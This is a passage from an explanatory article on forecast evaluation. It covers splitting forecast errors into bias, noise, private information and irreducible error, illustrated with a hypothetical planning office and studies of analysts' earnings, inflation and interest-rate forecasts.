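Here z is the private information, E(y|I) − E(y|X), which is how far the forecaster's additional knowledge should move the forecast. For the informed office it is +2 months for a permit project and −2 months for any other. The last term, e, is what nobody with the forecaster's information could have foreseen, so it is the rational error with its sign reversed. The forecast is

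F = E(y|X) + b(X) + z + v

where v is noise. This equation assumes that the bias depends only on X and that the forecaster gives the private information exactly the weight it deserves.

Subtracting the outcome from the forecast gives

F − y = b(X) + v − e

The private information cancels because the forecast and the outcome both contain it. The benchmark doesn't have it, so the benchmark's error is −z − e. Since the parts are uncorrelated, each mean squared error is a simple sum:

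forecaster's mean squared error = average of b(X)² + variance of v + variance of e

benchmark's mean squared error = variance of z + variance of e

The variance of e is in both sums, so it disappears from the difference:

forecaster's mean squared error − benchmark's mean squared error = bias + noise − information advantage

In this formula, bias is the average squared bias, noise is the variance of v, and the information advantage is the variance of z. The benchmark for the informed office is 15 months for every project, and its mean squared error is 16. The office's own mean squared error is 25. The difference of 9 equals the bias of 9 plus the noise of 4, minus the information advantage of 4.

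A forecaster can therefore have more information than a benchmark uses and still be less accurate. The difference in their accuracy alone doesn't show how much of each error was unavoidable, because the unavoidable part is in both errors and cancels in the subtraction.

### Recovering the parts from forecasts and outcomes

The next step is to remove from both the forecast and the outcome whatever X predicts:

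F* = F − E(F|X) = z + v

y* = y − E(y|X) = z + e

Private information is all that the two remainders have in common. Their covariance, which is the average of F* × y*, is therefore the variance of z. The other two parts follow by subtraction:

information advantage = covariance of F* and y*

noise = variance of F* − covariance

variance of the rational error = variance of y* − covariance

We can try this on the informed office's records. Nothing in the evaluator's data distinguishes one project from another, so E(F|X) is the average forecast, 12 months, and E(y|X) is the average duration, 15 months.

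| Forecast (months) | Share of projects | Average duration | F* | Average y* | F* × average y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 17 | +4 | +2 | 8 |
| 12 | 50% | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 25% | 13 | −4 | −2 | 8 |

The products average 4, which is the information advantage. The forecasts have a variance of 8, so the noise has a variance of 8 − 4 = 4. The durations have a variance of 16, so the rational error has a variance of 16 − 4 = 12. These values are correct, and the evaluator found them without seeing any permits. The uninformed office's forecasts never vary, so by the same calculation its rational error has the full variance of 16.

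With richer data, the evaluator has to estimate both conditional expectations. De Silva and Thesmar train one algorithm to predict outcomes from X and another to predict the *forecasts* from X. They measure bias as the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions.

### When forecasters misjudge what they know

The calculation assumes that forecasters give private information the right weight, which de Silva and Thesmar call the most restrictive assumption in their framework. Without it, the table has other explanations. For example, the office might have private information that supports forecasts of 17, 15 and 13 months for the three groups of projects, but double the differences between the groups and forecast 3 months too low on average. It would then forecast 16, 12 and 8 months without any noise.

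If the forecaster gives private information a weight of *a* instead of 1, the covariance becomes *a* times the variance of z, and the variance of F* becomes the noise variance plus *a*² times the variance of z. Every row below fits the office's records equally well.

| Weight on private information | Variance of private information | Error variance from the wrong weight | Error variance from noise | Error variance from rational error |
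|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |

The last three columns always add up to 16. Depending on the weight, the unavoidable part could be anywhere from half to seven eighths of the spread, and weights below 0.5 would make it even smaller. An evaluator who assumes a weight of 1 when forecasters overreact to private information will overestimate both how much they know and how noisy they are. The weight doesn't affect the estimate of b(X), because private information averages zero for any given X.

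De Silva and Thesmar tried to estimate the weight using the number of analysts who follow each company. Averaging more analysts' forecasts should reduce noise, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make in weighing the same information. The method assumes that noise is inversely proportional to the number of analysts and that this number is unrelated to private information. The estimated weight was about 1 for short-term forecasts and above 1 for longer-term ones. Noise still increased with the forecast horizon, but less steeply.

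De Silva and Thesmar were not confident in the assumption about the number of analysts and left these results to an appendix. The assumption about noise is also doubtful. When they estimated noise separately for companies with few and many analysts, it didn't approach zero as the number of analysts grew. For forecasts one year ahead, it fell from 1.8% of mean squared earnings with a single analyst to an extrapolated 0.4% with infinitely many. For forecasts three years ahead, it fell from 6.5% to 3.2%. De Silva and Thesmar suggest that analysts share some of their noise. Overreaction to shared private information could produce the same pattern.

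Forecasts of company revenues provide more direct evidence of misweighting. Taipliadis (2024) found that analysts respond asymmetrically to signals, and that this bias predicts their errors out of sample, in forecasts whose outcomes were not used to estimate it. If analysts treat private signals about earnings the same way, a weight of exactly 1 is at best an approximation.

### Company earnings one to three years ahead

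De Silva and Thesmar applied the method to American companies outside finance that announced earnings between 1990 and 2020. For each company, they used the median of the forecasts that analysts issued within 45 days of the latest annual results. The benchmark uses data from company accounts and share prices, and they trained each year's algorithm on a rolling five-year window.

The table gives mean squared errors from their 2021 working paper as percentages of mean squared earnings per share. Someone who always forecast zero earnings would score 100%.

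| Years ahead | Analysts | No change from latest earnings | Linear regression | Random forest | Random forest that also uses the analysts' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 20.1% | 21.9% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 36.7% | 34.9% | 31.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 42.4% | 35.1% | 30.7% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

Analysts are clearly the best single source of earnings forecasts one year ahead, but two years ahead they do worse than assuming that earnings won't change. Their typical error, in ordinary rather than squared units, grows from about a third of the typical size of earnings at one year to about two thirds at three years.

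The decomposition attributes this reversal partly to worse judgment. In the 2021 version, the average estimate across seven algorithms put bias at 2.4% of mean squared earnings at one year, 11.4% at two and 12.6% at three. Noise rose from 1.6% to 5.2% and then 8.7%. (These figures don't add up to the gaps in the table, because the researchers divided earnings by the share price and removed extreme values before estimating them.)

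De Silva and Thesmar's 2021 working paper found that analysts' information advantage was roughly constant across horizons, at 5.7%, 4.6% and 5.6%, so bias and noise had to explain the whole decline. The version published in 2024 found instead that the advantage "decays rapidly" with the horizon, while bias and noise still increase strongly. This finding should replace the earlier one, and it also casts doubt on the 2021 figures for noise at long horizons. The method calculates noise by subtracting the information advantage from the variance of F*, so if the advantage is smaller and that variance is the same, noise must be larger.

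An advantage that shrinks at longer horizons is also easier to believe. An analyst who has just talked to a company's managers may know a lot about next year's orders but very little about orders three years away. Goldstein and Gorodnichenko (2022), in *Expectations Formation and Forward Information*, similarly report that professional forecasters' advance information affects their forecasts less at longer horizons.

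The increase in noise is more surprising, because forecasters who know little about the distant future should all forecast close to the long-run average, leaving little room for noise. Most standard models of expectations therefore imply that noise and bias shrink as the horizon lengthens. De Silva and Thesmar propose that analysts mix a rational forecast with a rough first guess that is biased and noisy, and rely more on the guess when earnings are harder to predict. Their 2021 estimates of the weight on the rational forecast are 0.95 at one year, 0.85 at two and 0.78 at three. The model also correctly implies that forecasts are noisier for companies with volatile share prices, although it doesn't exactly match the amount of noise.

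### How far to trust the earnings estimates

The sample falls from 47,542 company-years at the one-year horizon to 10,831 at three years, and the companies that remain are larger, older and more profitable. This may be why the random forest appears slightly more accurate at three years than at two. When de Silva and Thesmar kept only cases with forecasts at all three horizons, bias and noise still increased with the horizon.

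A weak benchmark would make analysts seem better informed than they are. Public information that analysts use but the benchmark omits remains in both F* and y*, where it raises their covariance and looks like private information. At a one-year horizon, analysts are 4.6 percentage points ahead of the random forest but 10.8 points ahead of the linear regression, so using only the regression would more than double their apparent lead. Even the random forest uses only accounting data and share prices, so other public news, such as a newspaper report about a factory fire, counts as private information here.

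The benchmark can also be biased. Frank and colleagues found that machine-learning forecasts of earnings showed almost no bias one year ahead but overreacted strongly two years ahead, which they attribute to regularization and noisy data. Some of analysts' apparent bias at longer horizons may therefore come from the benchmark.

De Silva and Thesmar report small standard errors, mostly below half a percentage point, but warn that these are probably too small because they don't account for uncertainty in the machine's predictions. The standard errors also allow for correlation between years for the same company but not between companies in the same year, so they leave out the effect of common shocks such as recessions.

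### Giving the benchmark the analysts' forecast

A benchmark that ignores the analysts' forecast is a poor guide to bias in any single forecast. For one company, the difference between the forecast and the benchmark is b(X) + z + v. An analyst who has good reason to expect a company to lose its main customer will look too pessimistic against this benchmark. The private information averages out over all companies with the same X, but that doesn't help an investor who wants to know which companies' forecasts are too high today.

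Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, measure bias as the analysts' forecast minus the prediction of a random forest. The random forest's inputs include the analysts' forecast itself, along with public data on company accounts and the economy. They found that analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so at longer horizons. The analysts' forecasts were among the most important predictors, so they contained information that the public data did not.

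Bias has a different meaning when the benchmark uses the informed office's forecasts. Projects with forecasts of 16, 12 and 8 months take 17, 15 and 13 months on average, so the apparent bias is −1, −3 and −5 months. The average is still −3, but the average square rises from 9 to 11 because it now includes half of the noise. As with any grouping by forecast, these figures help people who rely on the forecasts but aren't evidence that the office has different beliefs about the three groups.

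The benchmark's mean squared error falls from 16 to 14, not to the 12 that would be possible with the permit records. When it combines the forecast with X in the best linear way, the improvement is

information advantage × information advantage / (information advantage + noise)

which is 4 × 4/8 = 2. Noise hides the other half of what the office knows, so the error of a combined forecast also overstates the unavoidable part. In de Silva and Thesmar's data, adding the analysts' forecast reduced the random forest's error from 15.6% to 10.0% at one year but only from 25.1% to 24.3% at three. The small improvement at three years could mean that analysts know little that far ahead, as the published version suggests, or that noise conceals much of what they know.

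Van Binsbergen and colleagues also criticize an influential linear method that Eric So published in 2013. The method predicts earnings with a regression on a few accounting variables, then uses the result to identify analysts' predictable errors. One objection is that the choice of variables relied on research showing which ones had worked in the past, so the forecasts used knowledge that nobody had at the time. Most of the method's ability to predict share returns disappeared after the 2000s.

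They also object that earnings don't depend linearly on the variables used to predict them. In a hypothetical example, projects with very small or very large crews might take longer than those with medium-sized crews. A straight line relating project duration to crew size could then have a slope of zero, and the evaluator would conclude that crew size is irrelevant. A forecaster who correctly accounted for crew size would seem to have private information.

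Their remaining objection is that So's linear forecasts were less accurate than the analysts' own, which makes them a strange standard for judging analysts. De Silva and Thesmar's results support this only at the one-year horizon. The linear regression in their table, which follows So's procedure, beats the analysts by 5 percentage points at two years and by nearly 12 at three. It is still much less accurate than the random forest at every horizon, so the case for a flexible benchmark doesn't depend on this objection.

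Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that shares in companies with overoptimistic forecasts later earned lower returns. This suggests that their measure captures real mistakes, which investors seem to have shared. The result doesn't show whether those mistakes were bias or noise, because either can mislead an investor who trusts a forecast.

### Noise among economists who forecast inflation

When many people forecast the same thing repeatedly, an evaluator can measure noise without a benchmark. Juodis and Kučinskas do this with quarterly forecasts of American inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, covering 1968 to 2019. Their model is

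forecast = the forecaster's own constant + the forecaster's own reaction × common news + noise

The simplest version uses the average forecast to represent the common news. Consider an economist whose forecast usually moves half as far as the average. If the average rises by 2 percentage points and this economist's forecast rises by 1.4 points, the usual reaction explains 1 point and the other 0.4 points are noise. A single survey can't separate the usual reaction from the noise, because someone who always reacts weakly to news might give the same answer as someone who was careless that day.

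Davies and Lahiri's model of biases and shocks assumed that a shock affects everyone's error equally, so differences in how forecasters react to news would end up in the idiosyncratic error. Juodis and Kučinskas instead count consistent over- or underreaction as bias, and estimate each part's share of an individual's mean squared error.

| Forecast horizon | Mean squared error | Bias | Noise | Irreducible error |
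|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 3.53 | 37.3% | 33.0% | 29.7% |
| 1 quarter ahead | 4.46 | 31.4% | 34.1% | 34.5% |
| 2 quarters ahead | 5.12 | 33.7% | 30.0% | 36.3% |
| 3 quarters ahead | 6.42 | 57.4% | 11.7% | 30.9% |
| 4 quarters ahead | 7.50 | 53.1% | 17.3% | 29.6% |

Only about a third of a typical professional's mean squared error was unavoidable, even though the average error over all forecasts was close to zero. An evaluator who checked only that average and attributed the remaining squared error to luck would overstate the role of luck about threefold.

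Reporting the division between bias and noise in decimals makes it look more certain than it is. Noise drops at horizons beyond two quarters mainly because the statistical procedure selected a model with more kinds of common news for those horizons. A more flexible model explains more of each person's forecasts, so less is left to count as noise. Most of the bias is also calculated by subtracting the other estimates from the total, so errors in those estimates affect it.

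Juodis and Kučinskas estimate the irreducible part by taking the errors of the average forecast, in which individual noise largely cancels, and removing whatever earlier errors could have predicted. A mistake that every economist makes in the same quarter, such as a brief wave of pessimism, would count as irreducible, as it does in the earlier models of common shocks.

Juodis and Kučinskas differ in this from de Silva and Thesmar, whose estimate includes shared moods because it starts from the median forecast. They also criticize de Silva and Thesmar's method because it needs an accurate estimate of the conditional expectation and rules out interactions between public and private information. For example, an analyst's conversation with managers might matter much more for a company in debt than for one with plenty of cash, but the model simply adds z to the forecast. Juodis and Kučinskas still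 consider the two papers complementary, and both papers find substantial noise.

Any private information an economist had about inflation could end up in the model's estimate of noise. Juodis and Kučinskas therefore tested whether each forecaster's estimated noise predicted inflation. Depending on the horizon, the relationship was statistically significant for 2% to 5% of the 141 forecasters, which is no more than chance would produce at the 5% level. Each test had limited data, so it could easily have missed a small amount of private information. But the result is plausible, since economists who forecast national inflation mostly see the same statistics, whereas analysts can question a company's managers.

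### Bias, information and noise in probability forecasts

Forecasts of yes-or-no events need a different model, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. Satopää and colleagues propose one called BIN, for bias, information and noise. In this model, all the relevant signals, past and future, add up to a hidden total, and the event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster estimates the total and converts the estimate into a probability. Bias is the average estimate minus the average total. Information is the covariance between the estimate and the total, and noise is the rest of the estimate's variance. This is de Silva and Thesmar's calculation applied to quantities that nobody observes directly, so the model assumes that they follow bell curves.

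The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about it, they would correct their forecasts, and nobody could detect the original noise from the corrected forecasts. For example, a forecaster with 0.4 of information and 0.4 of noise who made the best possible correction would look like a noise-free forecaster with 0.2 of information. This uses the same formula as the benchmark based on the informed office's forecasts: 0.4 × 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.2. Satopää and colleagues consider the assumption plausible when a forecaster's score rewards accuracy, since people would already have removed any errors they knew about.

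They applied the model to four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. The organizers had tried to improve forecasts by training people in probability, putting them in teams, and identifying the most talented. All three methods improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise, even the training, which was meant to reduce bias.

This result depends partly on the definition of noise. The main version of the model treats the forecasters in a group as interchangeable and gives the whole group a single level of bias. If half of them always forecast too high and the other half too low, the group's bias could be close to zero, and the differences between people would look like noise. Juodis and Kučinskas's method would count those differences as bias because it gives each forecaster a separate constant. Directly comparing the amounts of noise in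 the two papers would therefore be misleading.

### What "uncertainty" means in the Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the mean squared error with outcomes recorded as 0 or 1. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate reliability, resolution and uncertainty, the evaluator groups the cases by forecast. Reliability is the average squared difference between each forecast and how often the event happened after it. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared difference between how often the event happened in each group and how often it happened overall, which is the base rate. It measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcome, which equals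 the base rate times one minus the base rate.

The uncertainty term is not the irreducible part of the score, though its name makes it easy to think so. The example of two fair coin tosses, where the event is two heads and the base rate is 25%, shows why.

| What the forecaster sees | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither toss | Always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
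| The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1250 |
| Both tosses | 0% or 100% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| The first toss and an unrelated toss mistaken for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.0833 | 0.0208 | 0.1875 | 0.2500 |

Uncertainty is 0.1875 in every row, even for the forecaster who sees both tosses and never makes an error. It depends only on how often the event happens, so it equals the score of a forecaster who knows only the base rate. But the irreducible part depends on what the forecaster can see. It is 0.1875 for someone who sees neither toss, 0.125 for someone who sees the first, and zero for someone who sees both.

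Uncertainty minus resolution equals the irreducible part for a well-calibrated forecaster without noise, but not for the forecaster in the last row, an example from Satopää and colleagues. This forecaster has seen the first toss, so the irreducible part is 0.125, but uncertainty minus resolution is 0.1667. Noise from the unrelated toss reduces resolution by two thirds, from 0.0625 to 0.0208. It also makes reliability worse, because two heads come up after only half of the 100% forecasts. An evaluator could easily conclude that the forecaster is overconfident and poorly informed, even though the only fault is noise.

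De Silva and Thesmar's formula describes this case better. The forecasts have a variance of 0.1875 and a covariance with the outcome of 0.0625, so the information advantage over the base rate is 0.0625 and the noise is 0.125. There is no bias, so the Brier score is 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625 worse than the 0.1875 that someone would get by always saying 25%, even though the forecaster knows more.

Small groups also distort Murphy's terms. If ten independent events each have a 30% chance of happening, the number that happen usually won't be exactly three. This chance variation adds an average of 0.3 × 0.7/10 = 0.021 to the group's squared difference in reliability, and about as much to its squared difference in resolution if there are many groups. It therefore makes the forecaster look worse calibrated, but better at telling events apart, than they really are. The two additions cancel in the Brier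 score, so the distortion can't be detected from the total score. With 1,000 events in the group, each addition would be only about 0.0002.

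## When a predictable error is not a mistake

So far, we have called forecast errors bias when they don't average to zero across cases that share characteristics the forecaster knew. This judges the forecasts against the conditional expectation, which assumes that the forecaster could have worked it out, was trying to report it, and didn't change the outcome by doing so. When one of these assumptions fails, a sound forecaster can be wrong on average, and the errors may look just like those of someone who reasons badly.

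### Learning from a short history

Suppose a planning office opens in a new town, where projects take 15 months on average with a standard deviation of 4 months. Nobody in the office knows this. From experience elsewhere, the staff expect an average of 12 months, and their uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of 2 months. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for combining an initial belief with new evidence, gives this belief the same weight as 4²/2² = 4 finished projects. After n projects, the office's forecast is

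(4 × 12 + n × average duration so far) / (4 + n)

On average, it forecasts 12 months at first (an average error of −3 months), 13.5 months after four finished projects (−1.5 months) and 14.7 months after 36 (−0.3 months).

An evaluator looking back at the whole record sees mostly underpredictions, which raising the forecasts would have corrected, but the size of that correction depends on an average the office had not yet observed. If many such offices opened in towns whose true averages were scattered around 12 months, as the staff believed, their errors would average zero across the towns. Errors within one town don't average zero because the same unknown average affects every error there, so more projects from that town can't show whether the initial belief was unreasonable.

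This office learns quickly, so its predictable errors are excusable only for a short time. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson argue in *Learning About the Long Run* (2021) that learning can take decades when the quantity being forecast drifts slowly. They compared forecasts of the three-month US Treasury bill rate from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1981 and 2019 with those of a simulated Bayesian learner. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

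| Quarters ahead | Professional forecasters | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| 2 | +0.34 | +0.27 |
| 3 | +0.52 | +0.40 |
| 4 | +0.70 | +0.51 |

The learner starts in 1951 and updates its beliefs with each quarter's interest rate. It knows that the rate is the sum of a permanent part, which wanders without returning to any fixed level, and a temporary part, which fades. It doesn't know how fast the temporary part fades or how much of each surprise is permanent. Quarterly changes come mostly from the temporary part, so the learner can infer little from them about the long run. If rates are more persistent than expected, the learner can't easily tell whether temporary surprises fade more slowly or more of each surprise is permanent. In simulations where the researchers set the true values, learners that began by expecting too little persistence still underestimated it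 considerably after almost 70 years.

The learner initially believes that about 9% of the variance of surprises is permanent, which was a reasonable view in 1951. Yields on long-term British government bonds had never risen above 6% since records began in 1727, and even the Napoleonic Wars hadn't moved them far. The rise in interest rates until the early 1980s and the long fall that followed had no precedent.

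However, Farmer and colleagues chose the initial beliefs that best reproduced the professionals' errors. The close match therefore shows that sensible people could have made such errors while learning, but it doesn't establish that the errors arose this way. The method is also flexible enough to produce the opposite errors. In the simulations, learners who began by expecting too much persistence overreacted to news, while the others underreacted. The match is looser for the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of American economic growth. Two years ahead, the office overpredicted growth by an average of 0.27 points, while the learner overpredicted it by 1.65.

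In the professionals' defense, a learner that started with much vaguer beliefs and followed the data more readily forecast interest rates no more accurately overall than one with firmer initial beliefs. Both learners' typical errors were only about 3% smaller than the professionals'. If the professionals were making a mistake, correcting it in the way that seems obvious today would have improved their forecasts little.

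Forecasters can also have too much to learn at once. Martin and Nagel (2022), in *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, model investors who price shares by predicting companies' cash flows from many company characteristics. The investors are Bayesian, start with correct beliefs about how large the characteristics' effects tend to be, and don't mind risk, so the return on a share is the outcome minus their forecast. But they have to estimate each effect from past data, and every estimate is a little off. A researcher who later regresses returns on the same characteristics will pick up these estimation errors.

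The errors are individually small, but the usual test combines them by summing the squared coefficients, scaled so that each would average 1 if investors knew the true effects. For J characteristics, the sum would then average J, with a standard deviation of √(2J). Estimation errors multiply the average by some factor between 1 and 2. If the factor is 1.3, the sum for 10 characteristics averages 13 instead of 10, a small difference relative to the standard deviation of 4.5. With 500 characteristics and proportionally more companies, the sum averages 650 instead of 500, and the standard deviation is only 32. The researcher will then almost certainly find that the errors were predictable in hindsight, even though the investors had no way to predict them.

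Martin and Nagel propose testing whether a rule estimated on one period's errors predicts the errors of another period. Even a Bayesian forecaster can fail this test in a single history. The new planning office would fail it, because its early underpredictions predict later ones. A second check is whether the errors shrink as the forecaster gains experience. According to Farmer and colleagues, learning should be quick when a quantity isn't very persistent or repeats a regular pattern, as the weather does each day and each year. An office with records of 1,000 similar projects should already know their average duration.

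Economists who still see bias point to individual forecasters. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individuals typically overreact to news, even though the average forecast underreacts. When individuals raise a forecast, they tend to raise it too far. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to people departing from Bayesian updating by exaggerating the probability of outcomes that recent news has made more likely. Farmer and colleagues reply that their model explains the average forecast's underreaction and that individual overreaction could be added to it. They also note that individuals underreact when forecasting interest rates. The two accounts are compatible, so even if learning explains some of the errors, bias may explain others.

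### Changes of regime

Someone who knows exactly how the world works can still be wrong on average for years if it sometimes switches from one regime to another. In the early 1970s, Mexico pegged the peso to the dollar, yet traders priced pesos for future delivery below the peg. They looked consistently too pessimistic until 1976, when the government let the currency float and it lost almost half its value. Economists have called this kind of situation a peso problem ever since.

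Suppose traders thought there was a 10% chance each year that the peso would lose half its value. Their best forecast was then 5% below the peg. In a year when the peg held, the forecast was too low by 5% of the peg, and in a year when it broke, the forecast was too high by 45%. The average error is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 45 = 0. But there is a 59% chance of five years without a devaluation, and an evaluator with only those five years of data would find the forecast 5% too low every time.

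Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, extend this idea to errors that depend on current conditions. In their simplest model, the outcome is a multiple of some economic condition x, such as the strength of demand. The multiple is 2 in a responsive regime and 0.5 in an unresponsive one. On average, 90% of x carries over to the next period, and each regime has a 70% chance of continuing. Forecasters know all of this, including which regime they are in. If the current regime is the responsive one, they forecast

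0.9 × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5) × x = 1.395x

| Next period's regime | Probability | Average outcome | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 70% | 1.8x | −0.405x |
| Unresponsive | 30% | 0.45x | +0.945x |

The two errors cancel when weighted by their probabilities. But within each row, the error is proportional to x, which the forecasters knew. If the responsive regime happens to last unusually long, the evaluator's data contain too many errors from the first row, and the forecasters seem to have reacted too little to x. If the economy switches to the unresponsive regime unusually often, they seem to have reacted too much. The imbalance disappears in a long enough record, but Hajdini and Kurmann's simulations suggest that this would take longer than economic surveys have existed.

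Real surveys show such swings. Hajdini and Kurmann examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters in ten-year windows. They found that the average inflation forecast clearly underreacted to news in the 1970s and from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, but much less in the 1980s and after the mid-2000s. A fixed bias would not produce these swings, although some of them come from small samples.

They propose testing whether regime changes are a sufficient explanation by simulating rational forecasters many times in an economy with plausible regime changes and counting how often the errors are as predictable as the real ones. They did this with a standard model of the American economy in which monetary policy switches between regimes, and could not decisively reject rationality. But the policy switches contributed little to the simulated swings, which were also quite different from those in the survey.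 Rational forecasters could therefore make predictable errors, but these regime changes don't explain the ones professionals made.

Other economists think that each regime is new, so nobody could attach a probability to it in advance. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, studied the inflation forecasts of 24 professionals between 1969 and 2014. For each person, they estimated the average error and how errors varied with the latest revision to the forecast. These estimates shifted abruptly over time. They argue that the estimates should be constant if people have a fixed psychological bias, or if the economy switches between the same few regimes with fixed probabilities, so the shifts count against both theories.

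The argument is stronger against a fixed bias than against recurring regimes. The switching model implies constancy only in the long run, and Hajdini and Kurmann's simulations show large swings over ten-year windows even when the probabilities never change. About 50 forecasts per person may be too few to tell new regimes from an unusual run of old ones.

Later studies differ on when the shifts happened. Tabor's *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) summarizes Stillwagon's *Professional forecasters do not commit timeless errors* (2026), which allows for breaks in survey forecasts of inflation from 1969 to 2016. Once breaks are allowed for, the average forecast underreacts to news only after 1999. In earlier periods it was off on average, by an amount that changed from period to period, and the breaks roughly coincide with changes in the leadership of the Federal Reserve, the American central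 bank. In a similar analysis of 1970 to 2021, described in Tabor's *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor and Frydman use a different method to detect breaks and find that the average forecast significantly underreacts only from the spring of 1972 to early 1974.

Both analyses show that the estimate for the full period doesn't describe any particular part of it well. In Tabor's simpler comparison by era, an upward revision of 1 point in the 1970s left the forecast about 1.1 points too low on average, with a standard error of 0.6. From 1980 to 2019 it left the forecast only 0.07 points too low, which is indistinguishable from zero. But since the two analyses place the underreaction in different decades, an evaluator shouldn't put much trust in the exact dates from either method.

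Stillwagon's results for individual forecasters give more support to the bias explanation. After allowing for breaks, Stillwagon found statistically significant overreaction to news in every period. Tabor treats this as evidence against any constant bias, because the size of the overreaction changed. But the forecasters erred in the same direction in every regime, as Bordalo and colleagues would expect, and unforeseeable change doesn't obviously explain why.

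The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 shows how hard it is to say when a forecaster should have noticed a new regime. According to the *Dispatch*, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, kept forecasting a return to its 2% target while inflation kept rising. An outside evaluation by Ravn and Wilkins partly blamed the bank's main economic model, which assumed that changes in the exchange rate always affect prices to the same degree. A 2024 study, which came too late for the bank to use in 2021, found that about 17% of such a change reached prices when inflation was high, compared with 7% when it was low. The bank had seen its earlier forecasts fail by the time it made its 2023 and 2024 forecasts for 2025, which were also too low, although by much less.

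Tabor attributes both episodes to unforeseeable change rather than poor reasoning. That may be right for the first, which surprised nearly every major central bank. But if we applied this explanation to every bias that shifts over time, we could never use a record of errors to show that a forecaster had reasoned badly. The explanation is more convincing when its supporters can name the change and show that no evidence of it existed at the time of the forecast.

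### Aiming at something other than the mean

The conditional expectation is the best forecast only for someone who wants to minimize average squared error. Many people have other aims. For example, a shop has more reason to avoid running out of a product, which loses a sale and perhaps a customer, than to avoid having one item too many, which it only has to store.

Suppose each unit of underprediction costs three times as much as a unit of overprediction. Raising the forecast slightly adds 1 to the cost if the outcome is below the forecast and saves 3 if it is above. Call the probability that the outcome is below the forecast p. Raising the forecast is worthwhile until the two effects balance:

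p × 1 = (1 − p) × 3, so p = 0.75

The best forecast is therefore the 75th percentile of the outcomes, which on a bell curve is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. For projects that take 15 months on average with a standard deviation of 4 months, the office should forecast 17.7 months. Its forecasts would be 2.7 months too long on average, but removing that "bias" would make them more expensive to rely on.

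In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) reversed this reasoning. They assumed that the forecasts were rational and worked out which loss function would justify them, rather than assuming a loss function and testing the forecasts. In the simplest case, this requires only the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast. A share of 75% implies that the forecaster treats an underprediction as 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as bad as an overprediction of the same size.

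About 23% of the original planning office's projects finish within the 12 months it forecasts. For that to be the office's best forecast, overprediction would have to be about 0.77/0.23 = 3.3 times as harmful as underprediction by the same amount. That seems odd for a planner, since late projects usually cause more trouble than early ones, but some ratio of harms can always explain a single on-time share.

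Unequal costs may not explain the errors when there are several groups. If the office knew which projects needed permits, it should have aimed for the same percentile in both groups. Permit projects average 17 months and the others 13, each with a standard deviation of about 3.5 months. If both follow bell curves, only 7% of permit projects finish within 12 months, compared with 39% of the rest. To justify a 12-month forecast, overpredicting would have to be about 12 times as costly as underpredicting for permit projects, but only 1.6 times as costly for the rest. Unless overpredicting is far more costly for permit projects, no sensible set of costs explains both groups, and the office has neglected the permits. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann's formal test uses this principle to check whether one set of costs can explain the errors, given everything the forecaster knew. They applied it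 to forecasts of budget deficits in seven large economies by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, and found that allowing for unequal costs could change whether the forecasts were judged rational.

Another way to check whether a margin is deliberate is to see whether it grows with uncertainty. A deliberate margin of 0.67 standard deviations is 2.7 months when the standard deviation is 4 months and 1.3 months when it is 2. A planner who adds the same margin to every project, however predictable, is not following the rule.

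Those who doubt this explanation can ask where the costs come from. In a review of the subject in *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026) remark that forecasters rarely seem to use loss functions based on actual decisions, perhaps because the costs are hard to measure or nobody knows which decision the forecast will serve. An evaluator who infers the costs from the errors alone should therefore look for independent evidence, such as contracts that penalize late completion.

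A forecaster's best forecast can also differ from the mean when overestimates and underestimates matter equally. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, at the same rate in both directions, the same calculation gives p = 0.5, so the best forecast is the median. The median equals the mean for a bell curve but not for a skewed quantity. Project durations are often skewed, because a project can run years late but can't finish years early.

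If the logarithms of durations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (a lognormal distribution), the mean duration is e^0.5 = 1.65 times the median. With a median of 12 months, the mean is 19.8 months, so a perfect median forecast is 39% too low on average. A forecast of the single most likely duration, 4.4 months, is 78% too low on average.

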